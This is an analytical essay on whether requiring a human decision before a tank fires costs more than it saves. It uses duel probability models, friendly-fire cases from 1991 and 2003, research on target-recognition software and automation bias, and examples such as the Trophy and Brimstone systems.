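The time a commander spends thinking is often not the time the crew loses. Meade's sequence of searching, deciding and firing makes the steps look as if they follow one another, but several people and machines are working at once. Let *c* be how long the commander needs to check a target, and *m* how long the crew and machinery need to get the gun ready, both counted from the moment the commander sees the target. Let *r* be the time to release the shot. The delay due to the human decision is

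$$D = \max(0,\; c - m) + r$$

At Yakima, the gun wasn't ready until about seven seconds after the gunner had found the target. A commander who used three of those seconds for a check would have delayed the shot only by *r*, the time it takes to say "fire" and for the gunner to react. Saying "fire" takes perhaps a third of a second and the gunner's reaction about a quarter, so *r* is a little over half a second. If a turret readies the gun automatically in one second, the same three-second check delays the shot by two seconds plus *r*, or about two and a half seconds in total. A commander who presses the trigger saves the time it takes to tell the gunner.

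These are rough estimates for three common situations:

| What the commander still has to do | Likely delay | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Release a shot already decided on | 0.3 to 0.6 seconds | Reaction times, plus one spoken word |
| Take one good look at a clear target, with the gun ready | 1 to 2 seconds | Somewhat less than the 2.2 seconds at Yakima, which included moving the gun |
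| Settle a doubt about whose vehicle it is, with the gun ready | 3 seconds or more, with no fixed limit | A second look, or a question over the radio |

The second row is the least certain. Someone could test it fairly cheaply in a simulator by showing commanders vehicles with the gun already on target and timing how long they take to say "fire", once with only enemy vehicles on the screen and once with friendly vehicles mixed in. The difference would be the time spent checking whether the target is an enemy.

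The gunnery branch criticizes units that end most of their fire commands with "fire and adjust", a longer order that leaves the gunner to correct the aim and shoot again. It says this habit adds roughly one or two seconds to the time a crew takes to kill a target. By the estimates above, a proper look at the target takes as long, so a crew that gave up the habit could use the time to look and be no slower than before.

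In Engagement 65, releasing four shots at half a second each would take two of the 57 seconds. Four full looks of two seconds each would take eight, about a seventh of the time. A good crew would lose less time than that, because the commander of an Abrams has an independent thermal viewer. Krivitsky told Task & Purpose that in the new machine-gun exercises, the commander uses it to identify further targets while the gunner is still firing at the first. This lets the commander check the second vehicle before the gun is free to shoot at it.

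A tank crew can study the next target while aiming at the present one only if the commander and gunner are different people. If an army gives both jobs to one person, each check is more likely to delay firing. Some of the delay that people blame on human approval would then come from cutting the crew.

### A duel in which one side starts late

A branch of mathematics deals with how a late start affects a duel. *Stochastic Duels* (Williams and Ancker, 1963) models two opponents who fire at each other until one is dead. Each round has a fixed chance of killing, and the time between rounds varies at random. The paper also covers the case where one side surprises the other and starts firing first.

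The simplest version gives each side a *kill rate*, the chance per second that it destroys the other, and assumes that this rate stays constant. Call the rates *a* for the tank that waits for approval and *b* for its enemy. Suppose that the enemy starts *d* seconds earlier. During those seconds only the enemy can score, and the chance that the waiting tank survives them is

$$e^{-bd}$$

From then on both are shooting. The chance that neither has been hit after a further *t* seconds is *e* to the power −(*a* + *b*)*t*. Multiplying this by *a*, the rate at which the waiting tank kills, and adding up over all later moments gives its chance of hitting first:

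$$\int_0^\infty a\, e^{-(a+b)t}\, dt = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

To win, the tank has to survive the delay and then hit first, so

$$P(\text{win}) = e^{-bd} \times \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If both rates are 0.1 per second and neither tank is delayed, each side wins half the time. A one-second delay lowers the waiting tank's chance of winning from 50% to about 45%. A two-second delay lowers it to 41%, and a five-second delay to 30%.

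The rate of 0.1 is illustrative, but it isn't absurd. The crews at Yakima fired about every seven and a half seconds, and if three rounds in four killed, that would come to 0.1 per second. Slower or less accurate guns make a delay cheaper, and faster ones make it dearer. The next table gives the waiting tank's chance of winning when both sides have the same rate:

| Kill rate of each side | No delay | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s | 5 s |
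|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per second | 50% | 49% | 48% | 45% | 39% |
| 0.1 per second | 50% | 48% | 45% | 41% | 30% |
| 0.3 per second | 50% | 43% | 37% | 27% | 11% |

A commander who only has to release the shot takes about half a second, which lowers the tank's chance of winning the duel by two or three percentage points at the middle kill rate. A two-second look lowers it by nine points, or by 23 if both tanks kill three times as fast.

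The cost also depends on who saw whom first. With a head start of *h* seconds, a tank's chance of winning is

$$1 - e^{-ah} \times \frac{b}{a+b}$$

At rates of 0.1, a five-second head start gives a chance of about 70%. If the commander spends one of those seconds on a check, the chance falls to 66%. With a thirty-second head start, as in a good ambush, the same check lowers the chance by only about a quarter of a percentage point, from 97.5%. For a tank that is already five seconds behind, it lowers the chance by about three points. A one-second delay therefore reduces the chance most when the two sides start level, and at these rates the reduction is never more than five points.

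A better gun or crew can make up for the delay. For even odds, the waiting tank needs a kill rate about 24% higher than its enemy's if it is one second late, and 57% higher if it is two seconds late. *Tank Effectiveness* (Senn and Shephard, 1952) puts the wartime advantage of firing first at 30 to 50% on a similar measure. In this formula, an advantage of that size would offset a delay of between one and two seconds. The comparison is loose because the battles it covers involved several tanks on each side.

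A constant kill rate means that a tank is as likely to be destroyed in the first second after it appears as in any other. That isn't realistic for a single encounter, because an enemy who has just seen the tank still has to aim. Hoffman and colleagues describe how the Army's scoring method for single crews treated the chance of a hit in the first seconds as negligible, while a proposed method for platoons treated every second alike. They thought the platoon assumption might be a fair simplification for a long and chaotic battle. The formula still holds for a single encounter if both crews need the same few seconds to get ready, because those seconds cancel out.

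Applying the formula to more than two tanks is riskier. Gafarian and Ancker worked out a two-against-one duel in which one side's firing times varied less than a constant rate implies, and their results did not match those of the standard simpler models.

### When both guns fire on schedule

The duel formula gives the slower side a reasonable chance of winning because a late crew often benefits from luck, when the enemy happens to take a long time to hit. If firing times hardly vary, that luck disappears. Ancker and Williams (1965), in *Some Discrete Processes in the Theory of Stochastic Duels*, studied this case by fixing the time between rounds.

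Suppose that both tanks fire every seven and a half seconds, that each round kills with probability *p*, and that one tank always fires slightly before the other. Ignoring the shell's flight time for the moment, the late tank gets to shoot only if the early one has missed. The early tank then wins with probability 1/(2 − *p*), and the late one with probability (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*). If *p* is 0.75, these are 80% and 20%, whether the lag is a tenth of a second or three seconds. A pause that would lower a tank's chance of winning by half a percentage point under the constant-rate formula could therefore lower it from 80% to 20% if it made the tank fire second instead of first.

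At roughly 1,600 metres a second, a tank round takes about 1.25 seconds to cross 2,000 metres, so a crew that is half a second behind will fire before the enemy's round lands. The result is the same as if both had fired together. With *p* at 0.75, each tank is the only survivor 20% of the time, and in the remaining 60% they destroy each other.

The slower crew's chance of survival is 20% whether or not it fires before the enemy's round lands, but firing in time gives it a good chance of destroying the enemy tank. An army may consider that a much better result than losing a tank without destroying one. At 500 metres the enemy's round is in flight for only about a third of a second, so a commander who needs half a second to approve the shot may be hit before the crew can fire.

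Human crews are far less regular than this. One of Earl's tables gives the times of 39 first shots by a single battalion at the same target, with the same method, in daylight. The fastest took between four and six seconds, and the slowest between 19 and 21. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, was about four seconds.

Because crews vary this much, a small delay often doesn't change who fires first. If both sides' times follow a bell curve with that spread, a crew that is half a second slower on average still fires first 46% of the time. This falls to 43% for a crew one second slower and 36% for a crew two seconds slower. These figures are close to the winning chances from the constant-rate formula at 0.1 per second.

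If machines on both sides did everything up to the shot, and their times varied by only a fifth of a second, a tank that waited half a second for a person would fire first about 4% of the time. The human decision takes no longer than before, but it now determines which tank fires first in nearly every encounter where both start at the same moment. The argument that tank combat is too fast for a human decision is therefore much stronger for two automated tanks that spot each other simultaneously at short range than for two tanks with ordinary crews. An automated tank fighting an ordinary crew would still benefit from much of the crew's variation, since a slow or confused crew gives the automated tank's commander time to approve the shot.

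An extra second can also be worthwhile if it helps the crew pick the right target to shoot first. In another of Hoffman and colleagues' worked examples, again with invented enemy figures, a crew faces two tanks and three infantry fighting vehicles and scores its five hits after 4, 14, 23, 35 and 47 seconds. If it hits both tanks first, it has a 63% chance of being hit itself by the end. If it hits two infantry vehicles before the tanks, that chance rises to 74%, even with the same hit times. Software could also rank the targets by danger, probably faster than a commander, if it had identified them correctly.

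## How well crews and machines identify vehicles under time pressure

A two-second look at a target can lower a crew's chance of winning an even duel by about nine percentage points, though it barely changes the odds in a good ambush. Whether the look is worth the time depends on how many wrong shots it prevents. Crews and software both sometimes mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy, so the strict rule's value depends largely on how many of the software's mistakes a hurried commander would catch.

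### Seeing a vehicle and knowing what it is

A thermal sight forms its picture from heat. A running engine or a recently fired gun stands out against cold ground from far away, but flags and painted markings don't show up because they are usually about as warm as the metal around them. The crew has to identify the vehicle by its shape, which is blurred at long range.

In 1958, John Johnson, a US Army scientist, worked out how much detail people need to detect and identify military targets. He measured detail as the number of pairs of dark and light bars an observer could make out across the target's narrowest side. To succeed half the time, observers needed about one pair to detect that something was there and more than six to identify the type of vehicle.

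If a sight can separate *f* pairs of bars per milliradian (the angle that one metre covers at a distance of one kilometre), and the visible part of the target is *H* metres high, the range in kilometres at which an observer gets *N* pairs across it is

$$R = \frac{fH}{N}$$

For a tank 2.3 metres high and an illustrative sight with *f* at 5, the ranges are:

| Task | Pairs of bars needed | Range |
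|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is there | 1.0 | 11.5 km |
| Recognise a tank rather than a truck | 4.0 | 2.9 km |
| Identify a T-72 rather than an M60 | 6.4 | 1.8 km |

Dust, haze and hills would shorten the detection range considerably. But the last figure is close to 2,000 metres, the range beyond which crews have trouble telling vehicles apart, according to *Battle Command*.

A sharper sight that doubles *f* doubles all three ranges, so it also doubles the stretch of ground where a crew can see a vehicle but not know what it is. A modern gun can hit targets in much of that stretch. Cover makes identification harder. A tank showing only the top 70 centimetres of its turret would have to come within about 550 metres before the same observer could identify it half the time.

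Identifying a vehicle correctly half the time is a poor standard for opening fire, and Johnson's "identification" means only determining the type of vehicle. Even if it were always correct, it wouldn't help the gunners in the valley example, who had to tell one army's T-72s from another's.

### Friendly fire on the ground in 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews could hit vehicles that they couldn't identify, and some fired on their own side. That August, the Pentagon attributed 35 of the nearly 150 American battle deaths, or about 24%, to friendly fire. In 16 of the 28 incidents it listed, ground forces fired on other ground forces, killing 24 people and wounding 57.

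The Army counted twenty Bradleys destroyed, seventeen of them by friendly fire. It also counted nine Abrams destroyed, seven of them by friendly fire. American troops deliberately destroyed the other two to keep the Iraqis from capturing them.

These proportions are high partly because the Iraqis hit so little. If they had destroyed more American vehicles, the same number of mistakes would have made up a smaller share of the losses. For comparison, the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence* (2002), a report to the British Parliament on how units tell friend from foe, cites American historical research that puts fratricide at 10 to 15% of casualties. It also cites an analysis of British Army exercises suggesting that some 12% of ground engagements "could involve" fratricide, which is a looser measure than the share of engagements in which somebody actually shot a friend.

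Some friendly fire comes from aircraft, so it is not evidence of how well tank crews identify vehicles. Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, contains a minister's statement that friendly forces killed nine British soldiers in the Gulf War. All nine were in two Warrior armoured vehicles that American aircraft attacked.

One of the American ground incidents shows why studying a vehicle's outline more carefully would have been only a partial remedy. At about 2:30 a.m. on 27 February, part of the 3rd Armored Cavalry Regiment came upon five American engineers whose personnel carrier had broken down near the airfield at Umm Hajul. The cavalry troop had heard that more than 500 Iraqis held the airfield. One engineer tried to signal by switching his night-vision goggles on and off, but the cavalry opened fire and killed one of the engineers. Investigators for the GAO, the US Congress's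 audit office, found that the cavalry had crossed into another American corps's sector. They attributed most of the critical factors to the regiment and some to the engineers.

The other incident happened during a night battle on the same date. According to the trade publication Defense Update, two rocket-propelled grenades hit an Abrams without damaging it. The crew of another American tank saw the flashes in their thermal sight and mistook them for an enemy gun firing, which was a reasonable inference in the middle of a battle. They shot at the source and killed Americans.

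At Umm Hajul the crews expected Iraqis, and in the night battle crews had just seen what looked like a muzzle flash. In both cases they relied heavily on a strong expectation when they should have relied on a clear view of the vehicle.

### Two Challengers near Basra

British troops had better sights and more identification equipment by 2003, but a British tank still destroyed another that year. The facts below come mainly from the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013). The court was deciding whether claims by injured soldiers and a widow could go to trial, so it recited the facts without testing them through witness evidence.

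In the early hours of 25 March 2003, on the fourth day of the British offensive to take Basra, several Challenger 2 tanks of the Queen's Royal Lancers, part of the Royal Regiment of Fusiliers battle group, were at a dam. They were hull down, with the ground hiding most of each tank from the enemy. Just after midnight, a Challenger 2 from a different battle group, the Black Watch's, crossed to the enemy side of a canal and took up a guarding position some way to the south-east.

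At about 12:50 the lieutenant commanding that tank saw two hot spots in his thermal sight that he thought might be people moving in and out of a bunker. He described the location to a sergeant, who couldn't find the hot spots because the description was wrong. The lieutenant then saw four more hot spots in the same area, and the sergeant gave him permission to fire.

The gun fired the first high-explosive shell at about 1:20, half an hour after the first sighting. It landed short of one of the Challengers at the dam, and the blast threw off the men on top of the tank, who were the hot spots. The second shell entered the tank and killed Corporal Stephen Allbutt and Trooper David Clarke. Together, the two shells seriously injured two others.

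The lieutenant didn't know that the Fusiliers' battle group was at the dam. He had also lost his bearings and didn't realize that he was firing back across the canal.

This was human in the loop in the strictest sense, with one person choosing the target and a second approving it. The last section estimated that a commander might need three seconds or more to settle a doubt about a target. These two people had thirty minutes, about six hundred times that minimum. Extra time only helps if it brings in new information, though, and almost everything that came in during the half-hour seemed to confirm that the target was a bunker. Four more hot spots fit a bunker with people in it, but they fit a tank with its crew on the roof as well.

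The sergeant's approval was a weak check because he could not see the target and had only the description from the lieutenant, who was mistaken about where he was looking. In hindsight, the failed attempt to find the hot spots was a clue that the location was wrong. A second person catches more mistakes when they can see the target from another position or know from another source where friendly units are.

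Defense Update reports that both tanks carried working identification devices, but these were little use because the ground hid most of the target, which was 4,000 yards (about 3.7 kilometres) away. Thirty-two other Challengers began the war without identification kit because three containers of it had gone missing in the theatre of operations. A day after the deaths, the Ministry of Defence said in *Corporal Stephen Allbutt and Trooper David Clarke killed in Iraq* that such accidents remain a risk despite "excellent night vision equipment and combat identification measures".

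Findings about friendly fire can take years to reach the public. In another incident that month, a Royal Marine landing craft came under friendly fire south of Basra. The inquiry was complete by December 2003, but the final report came out only in February 2006, according to the *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The committee also describes a database of fratricide incidents going back to 1950, of which the ministry had done only limited analysis. That is one reason nobody can give a reliable rate of wrong shots per engagement.

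Heller could fairly cite this case, since two trained soldiers with ample time did worse than critics of autonomous weapons tend to assume soldiers do. But very little of the vehicle was visible for recognition software to identify. A computer with data on the tank's position, the direction of its gun and the location of every British unit could have warned the crew or locked the trigger. The claimants alleged that the ministry should have supplied similar technology, including devices that confirm whether a vehicle is friendly and equipment that shows a crew where it is and which way it is looking. Either kind of equipment could leave the decision to fire with a person.

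### How accuracy grows with time

Unlike the Basra crew, a British crew on exercise at Castlemartin in Wales made its mistake quickly. Forces News reports that soldiers in a Warrior spotted a Challenger 2 through a thermal scope at around 500 metres and took it for an enemy tank. They carried out an emergency shoot, firing the cannon on fully automatic until it was empty. Five inert practice rounds hit the Challenger and bounced off without hurting its crew.

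At 500 metres a thermal sight should give more than enough detail to identify a whole tank, so a longer look would probably have helped. Laboratory work also suggests that more time helps. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2002), undergraduates played a video game in which men appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone. They pressed one button to shoot and another to hold fire. With 850 milliseconds to respond, they made few errors, and their racial bias showed mainly in their speed, as they shot armed black men faster than armed white men. When the researchers cut the time to 630 milliseconds, the bias showed in their errors instead, and they shot unarmed black men more often than unarmed white men.

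Students looking at photographs of men in parks and car parks are in a very different situation from a tank crew, but the result suggests that people with too little time to take in the evidence fall back on what they expect to see. A crew told to expect 500 Iraqis would therefore tend to identify what it sees as Iraqi.

Psychologists often describe such choices with a diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one answer strongly enough. In the simplest version, with both answers equally likely beforehand, the average time needed to bring the error rate down to *e* is

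$$T = \tau\,(1-2e)\,\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

Here τ measures how slowly evidence arrives, so it is small for a clear view and large for a blurred one. The values of half a second and two seconds below are illustrative. The times exclude the roughly 0.3 seconds it takes to see anything and respond.

| Error rate | Clear view (τ = 0.5 s) | Poor view (τ = 2 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 s | 1.7 s |
| 10% | 0.9 s | 3.5 s |
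| 5% | 1.3 s | 5.3 s |
| 1% | 2.3 s | 9.0 s |

In this model, a crew that takes an average of two seconds to identify a vehicle is wrong less than 2% of the time with a clear view and almost 18% of the time with a poor one. A fixed time allowance for approval would therefore be more than enough for a tank seen broadside at 600 metres, but of little use for half a turret seen at 2,500 metres.

The model also assumes that waiting always brings more evidence, which wasn't true at Basra, and that the person starts out neutral. Someone who starts out fairly sure that a vehicle is hostile needs less evidence to shoot, which saves time but leads to quick, confident mistakes when the belief is wrong.

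### What recognition software gets wrong

Software can compare an image with stored examples far faster than a person can, and supporters of ATLAS, the Army's targeting aid for tanks, have claimed that it is also much more accurate. The 98% figure that gets repeated appears in The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare*, where General Murray says that the Army often made soldiers gunners if they could identify close to 70% of the threats on a set of flashcards, and that the software could now identify images of threats up to 98% of the time.

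This remark comes from an interview, with no test report, list of vehicles, or details of the distance or weather in the images. "As much as" suggests the best result rather than a typical one. The Army doesn't appear to have published accuracy figures for ATLAS that would confirm or refute the claim. Identifying a vehicle on a flashcard is also easier than identifying a moving tank behind a bush, for soldiers and probably for software.

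Published research shows how a figure like that can mislead. MSTAR, a much-studied public collection of radar images from the 1990s, includes T-72s and other military vehicles. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, reported an average accuracy of 99% in sorting ten types of target. But Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Noncausality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found that the ground behind a vehicle in MSTAR correlates with its type, and that such networks partly relied on the ground to identify the vehicle. A network like that could score very well on the test images and do much worse on a T-72 in a different field.

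A change of viewing angle can similarly reduce accuracy. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate. It Was More Like 25%* (2021), Defense One reported on an experimental program that had learned to find a single missile from an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about a quarter of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, was more troubled by the program's confidence score, which stayed near 90%, so a commander would have seen a high score even when the program was wrong.

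People who know that software is being used to detect them can also evade it by changing how they look or move. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how engineers working for DARPA spent six days training a system to detect approaching people, using a squad of US Marines. They then invited eight Marines to try to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled along under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry would have noticed the Marines giggling under the box, but the system had learned to detect people by how they look when they walk.

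Crews can make a vehicle harder to recognize by welding screens and cages onto the turret, which changes its outline, or by covering the hull with branches. Unfamiliar vehicles cause a related problem. A simple classifier assigns every vehicle to one of the types it was trained on, so it will label a new ambulance as whichever of those it most resembles unless engineers have added a "none of these" option. Decoys may fool a person as easily as a machine, but they are less dangerous to friendly forces because the worst they usually do is make a tank waste a round and reveal its position.

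Even if the 98% figure were accurate, the share of boxes drawn around the wrong vehicle would depend on how many of the vehicles present were hostile. Suppose the software correctly labels 98% of enemy vehicles and 98% of all others. If 500 of 1,000 vehicles are hostile, it marks 490 of them and 10 others, so 2% of its boxes are wrong. If only 100 are hostile, it marks 98 of them and 18 others, so nearly 16% of its boxes are wrong. The second case is closer to a retreat through a friendly column or a road full of civilian lorries, where a wrong shot does the most harm.

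### Correcting the machine or copying it

A commander who approves whatever the software marks would let through all of those errors. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people do this. Volunteers with simulated control of an armed drone saw a quick series of images, each with a symbol for enemy or civilian, and then one of them again without its symbol. They had to recall the symbol and choose whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their minds. They didn't know that the robot's opinions were random.

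When the robot disagreed, people usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike to make them take the choice seriously.

The experiment was deliberately hard. People who only half remember an image have some reason to listen to anyone who sounds more certain, whereas a tank commander can see the target. But the volunteers made up their own minds before they heard the advice. A commander whose screen already shows a box around a vehicle never forms a separate opinion, and so might be more likely to copy the machine.

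People can also trust an automated aid too little. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), whose team included Army researchers, showed students slides of the terrain at Fort Sill in Oklahoma and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable, unless someone explained why it might err. With an explanation they relied on it more, including when they shouldn't have. People's trust in an aid therefore depends on what they have recently seen and been told, and it can be a poor guide to how good the aid is.

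*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017) reports an experiment in which 28 soldiers searched a virtual landscape for human figures, by day and at night, and decided which were hostile. In some trials, software highlighted figures without labelling them as friend or enemy. The highlighting helped soldiers find figures, particularly at night, and they were better at telling friend from enemy among the highlighted figures than among the rest. This is one of the few favourable results for aided target recognition with soldiers as participants.

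The researchers also varied which side the software tended to highlight. When it highlighted mostly enemies, soldiers became more willing to call a highlighted figure hostile, though they adjusted less than the odds justified. Soldiers can therefore take a highlight as a hint about identity even if the designers intend it only to draw attention. This weakens the Army's assurance that ATLAS suggests targets without determining whether they are hostile, because the crew may treat a suggestion as evidence that the target is hostile.

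Experience with AI also affects how much people rely on its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could conceivably leave tank crews worse at catching errors than no course would, so an army would want to test this before relying on crews to catch them.

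### Two seconds to approve a highlighted target

These results allow a rough answer to whether a two-second approval saves more tanks than it loses. Let *m* be the share of highlighted vehicles that are friendly, and *h* the share of those that the commander wrongly approves. Let *k* be the chance that a shot at a friendly tank destroys it. When the vehicle really is an enemy, let *c* be the drop in the chance of winning the duel because of the look. The look saves more of an army's own tanks than it loses if

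$$m\,(1-h)\,k > (1-m)\,c$$

This example uses the same kill rates as before, 0.1 per second on each side, and sets *k* at 0.75. The commander might catch half of the software's mistakes, making *h* 0.5. A more pessimistic estimate, based on the drone experiment, is 0.28, because a commander who would be right 70% of the time alone but defers to the software in six out of ten disagreements catches only 28% of its mistakes. The table shows how many of the highlighted vehicles would have to be friendly for the commander's look to break even.

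| Situation | Cost of a two-second look | Catches half of mistakes | Catches 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides ready at the same moment | 9.1 points | 19% friendly | 30% friendly |
| Ambush with a 30-second head start | 0.6 points | 1.4% friendly | 2.6% friendly |

In an ambush, having the commander look before firing is worthwhile even with quite good software. If the software were wrong about 2% of its detections, the look would be justified if the commander caught half of the errors, but not if he caught only 28%. When the two sides meet on even terms at close range, the look loses more tanks than it saves unless friendly and enemy vehicles are badly mixed up. The 16% error rate from the example with few enemies comes close to justifying the look there, but falls short.

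These numbers give equal weight to a tank lost to the enemy and a tank lost to friendly fire, though many soldiers and most governments would think the second worse. They also leave out civilians, ambulances and surrendering crews, and including them would strengthen the case for looking before firing. But the numbers omit some disadvantages of looking too. A commander who looks will sometimes refuse to shoot a real enemy, and losing a duel leaves the enemy tank free to shoot at others. The full disadvantage of looking applies only when the gun is ready before the commander starts to look.

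What the commander looks at during the two seconds probably matters as much as their length. The National Interest reports that when soldiers tried a virtual prototype of ATLAS, selecting a picture of a possible target swung their sensor onto it, and they easily lost track of where they had been scanning. The developers added a way to return to the earlier view. A commander with a close-up of a tank and no sense of its surroundings is in a similar position to the lieutenant near Basra, who could see hot spots clearly enough but didn't know which way he was facing. Next to the close-up, a map showing friendly units and the gun's direction would give the commander information that the recognition software may not have used.

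An army could also measure *h* for its own crews by putting enemy boxes around friendly vehicles during simulator training, without warning, and counting how many the commanders shoot. If commanders with two seconds to decide approve nearly all of these shots, the human decision adds delay but very little protection. The army would then do better to give commanders longer to look where the tactical situation allows it, or to give them a separate source of information about where friendly units are.

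## Weapons that already fire without a human decision on each target

Some weapons already in service attack whatever meets conditions that people set beforehand, once someone has switched them on or launched them. No one can then refuse an individual shot, as a commander can even with only two seconds to check a highlighted vehicle. The record of these weapons is better evidence about advance authorisation than a hypothetical scenario.

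The active protection system is the weapon of this kind most closely tied to tanks, since it is mounted on them and shoots down rockets and missiles aimed at them. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers 17 models that physically stop the projectile, all of which can detect it and fire without anyone's approval. The oldest dates from 1978, so armies had accepted this kind of automatic fire long before the current debate about autonomous weapons.

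### A third of a second

Israel began fitting its Trophy system to Merkava tanks in 2010. Several radars around the tank detect incoming objects, and a computer classifies them because, as Breaking Defense notes, the system should not fire at every bullet or bird. According to the datasheet *Trophy*, the system then tracks the threat, calculates where to intercept it and alerts the crew. If the projectile endangers the tank, a launcher fires at it. Shephard Media's *Active vehicle protection comes to the forefront* describes the countermeasure as several explosively formed penetrators, slugs of metal that an explosive charge shapes and propels.

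The alert tells the crew that someone is shooting at them. It doesn't ask for permission, and usually there would be no time to give it. A projectile that starts *d* metres away and flies at *v* metres a second arrives after

$$t = \frac{d}{v}$$

At 300 metres a second, a reasonable round figure for an anti-tank rocket, the times are:

| Fired from | Time until it arrives | Time left after a half-second approval |
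|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.17 s | None |
| 100 m | 0.33 s | None |
| 500 m | 1.7 s | 1.2 s |
| 3,000 m | 10 s | 9.5 s |

A rocket fired from 100 metres away arrives in about the time a person needs to choose between two buttons, and the system has to hit it some way short of the tank. A missile travelling at the same speed from 3,000 metres leaves ten seconds, ample time for a yes-or-no decision, provided the sensors detect the launch. If the radar first detects the missile 300 metres out, the crew has one second, however far away the launcher is.

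Even a quick human response would prevent a fast active protection system from stopping grenades fired at close range. The Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* quotes estimates from a Congressional Budget Office working paper. A system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop a rocket-propelled grenade fired from within 10 metres, while one that takes 300 milliseconds could stop it only from 30 to 100 metres or more. Adding a person who responds in 300 milliseconds would give the first system about the same reaction time as the second.

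An army could still require human approval for the long-range shots and automate the rest, but it would gain very little, because a person would have hardly anything to check. The hardest thing for a gunner to judge about a vehicle is whose it is. That doesn't matter for a rocket about to hit the tank, since the crew would want to stop it even if a confused ally had fired it. Nobody has to consider whether the rocket is surrendering, either. The computer tests whether something fast is about to hit the tank, which is almost exactly the reason for shooting. Resemblance to a T-72 is a much less reliable test of whether a vehicle is an enemy tank that the crew may lawfully destroy.

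The test can still fail, because here too an enemy who knows a fixed test can exploit it. The Russian RPG-30 launcher has a second tube that fires a small decoy a fraction of a second before the main rocket, so that the protection system will shoot at the decoy instead. In this case, the failure endangers the tank's own crew.

### Infantry beside the tank

The crew decides whether to switch the system on, and can override it or shut it down. Leonardo DRS's *Trophy Active Protection System* advertises protection zones that users can define for different situations, so a crew could presumably exclude the side where its own infantry are walking. According to details SIPRI cites, Trophy on an uncrewed vehicle shuts down if the vehicle loses its link to the remote operator. This cautious design leaves the vehicle unprotected rather than letting the system fire unsupervised.

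The main danger is to people standing nearby. The Congressional Research Service notes that most systems under development at the time used explosive interceptors, and warns that automatic firing makes the risk to soldiers and civilians more worrying. It suggests that crews might have to switch the system off near their own infantry or in towns. But towns are also where someone with a rocket can most easily get within 100 metres of a tank.

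It is hard to establish how often this has hurt anyone. An industry official told Defense Daily that Trophy would fail a US Army safety review because its "shotgun-like" countermeasure threatened troops on foot. UK Defence Journal quotes the company's side as claiming numerous interceptions in combat since 2011 with no injuries to crews or dismounted troops. The claim doesn't mention civilians, though SIPRI says Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014. Leonardo DRS also calls the intercept "non-explosive", which seems to contradict the use of explosively formed penetrators unless it means only that the slugs themselves don't explode. Other makers reduce the danger by firing later. European Security & Defence's *Active protection systems* (2024) describes a system from the American firm Artis that fires when the threat is centimetres from the vehicle.

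Trophy's benefit looks large. In Lebanon in 2006, missiles reportedly hit about 50 Merkavas and penetrated about 20, with 23 crew casualties. In Gaza in 2014, after Israel had fitted Trophy, there were no confirmed tank losses. The enemy and Israel's tactics had also changed, so the difference can't all be attributed to Trophy. *Active Protection Systems (APS) Program* (2018), from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, warns that even a successful interception can leave some damage to the vehicle or crew.

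Many people who oppose autonomous weapons accept this arrangement, mostly because the target is a projectile. But Trophy also calculates where the shot came from and passes the position to the crew. If an army used that position to aim and fire the gun automatically, a system for stopping rockets would become one for killing the people who launch them, with no change to the radar. David Whetham and Kenneth Payne, writing on the blog Defence-in-Depth, expect autonomy to spread through defensive systems, partly because nobody has a firm definition of a defensive weapon. In this case there is a fairly clear place to stop, between firing automatically at a rocket and firing automatically at the person who launched it.

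### A missile that looks for tanks

Brimstone, a British missile, attacks vehicles with people in them. The Royal Air Force wanted a weapon that a fast jet could fire at Soviet armoured columns without anyone keeping a laser on each tank. The missile entered service in 2005, 14 years after the Soviet Union dissolved. A radar in its nose scans the ground ahead and compares what it detects with the signature of an armoured vehicle.

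Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, lists the data that each missile needs before launch. A squadron leader briefing an American audience, he included:

- the target's latitude, longitude and altitude;
- the distance at which the missile starts searching;
- the distance at which it stops;
- the point at which it destroys itself if it has found nothing;
- the attack mode.

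In a point attack, all the missiles search the same area. In a column attack, each missile attacks a different vehicle in the line, according to the order of release. In an area attack, a salvo of three to twelve missiles spreads out over separate patches of ground.

People therefore choose the area and the kind of target, and the missile selects the vehicle. SIPRI adds that the operator must judge before launch whether friendly forces or civilians might be in the area. After launch in this mode, nobody approves the particular tank or can stop the attack, so the human is out of the loop by the definitions used here.

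The permission lasts only a very short time, though. Brimstone's range from a jet was about 12 kilometres, which a missile travelling at the speed of sound covers in around 35 seconds. The example of the captain's orders used a made-up rate of one event every ten hours that would make them wrong. At that rate, the chance of such an event during the flight is about 0.1%. But the period that matters starts when someone last looked at the valley. If that was twenty minutes before launch, the chance is over 3%.

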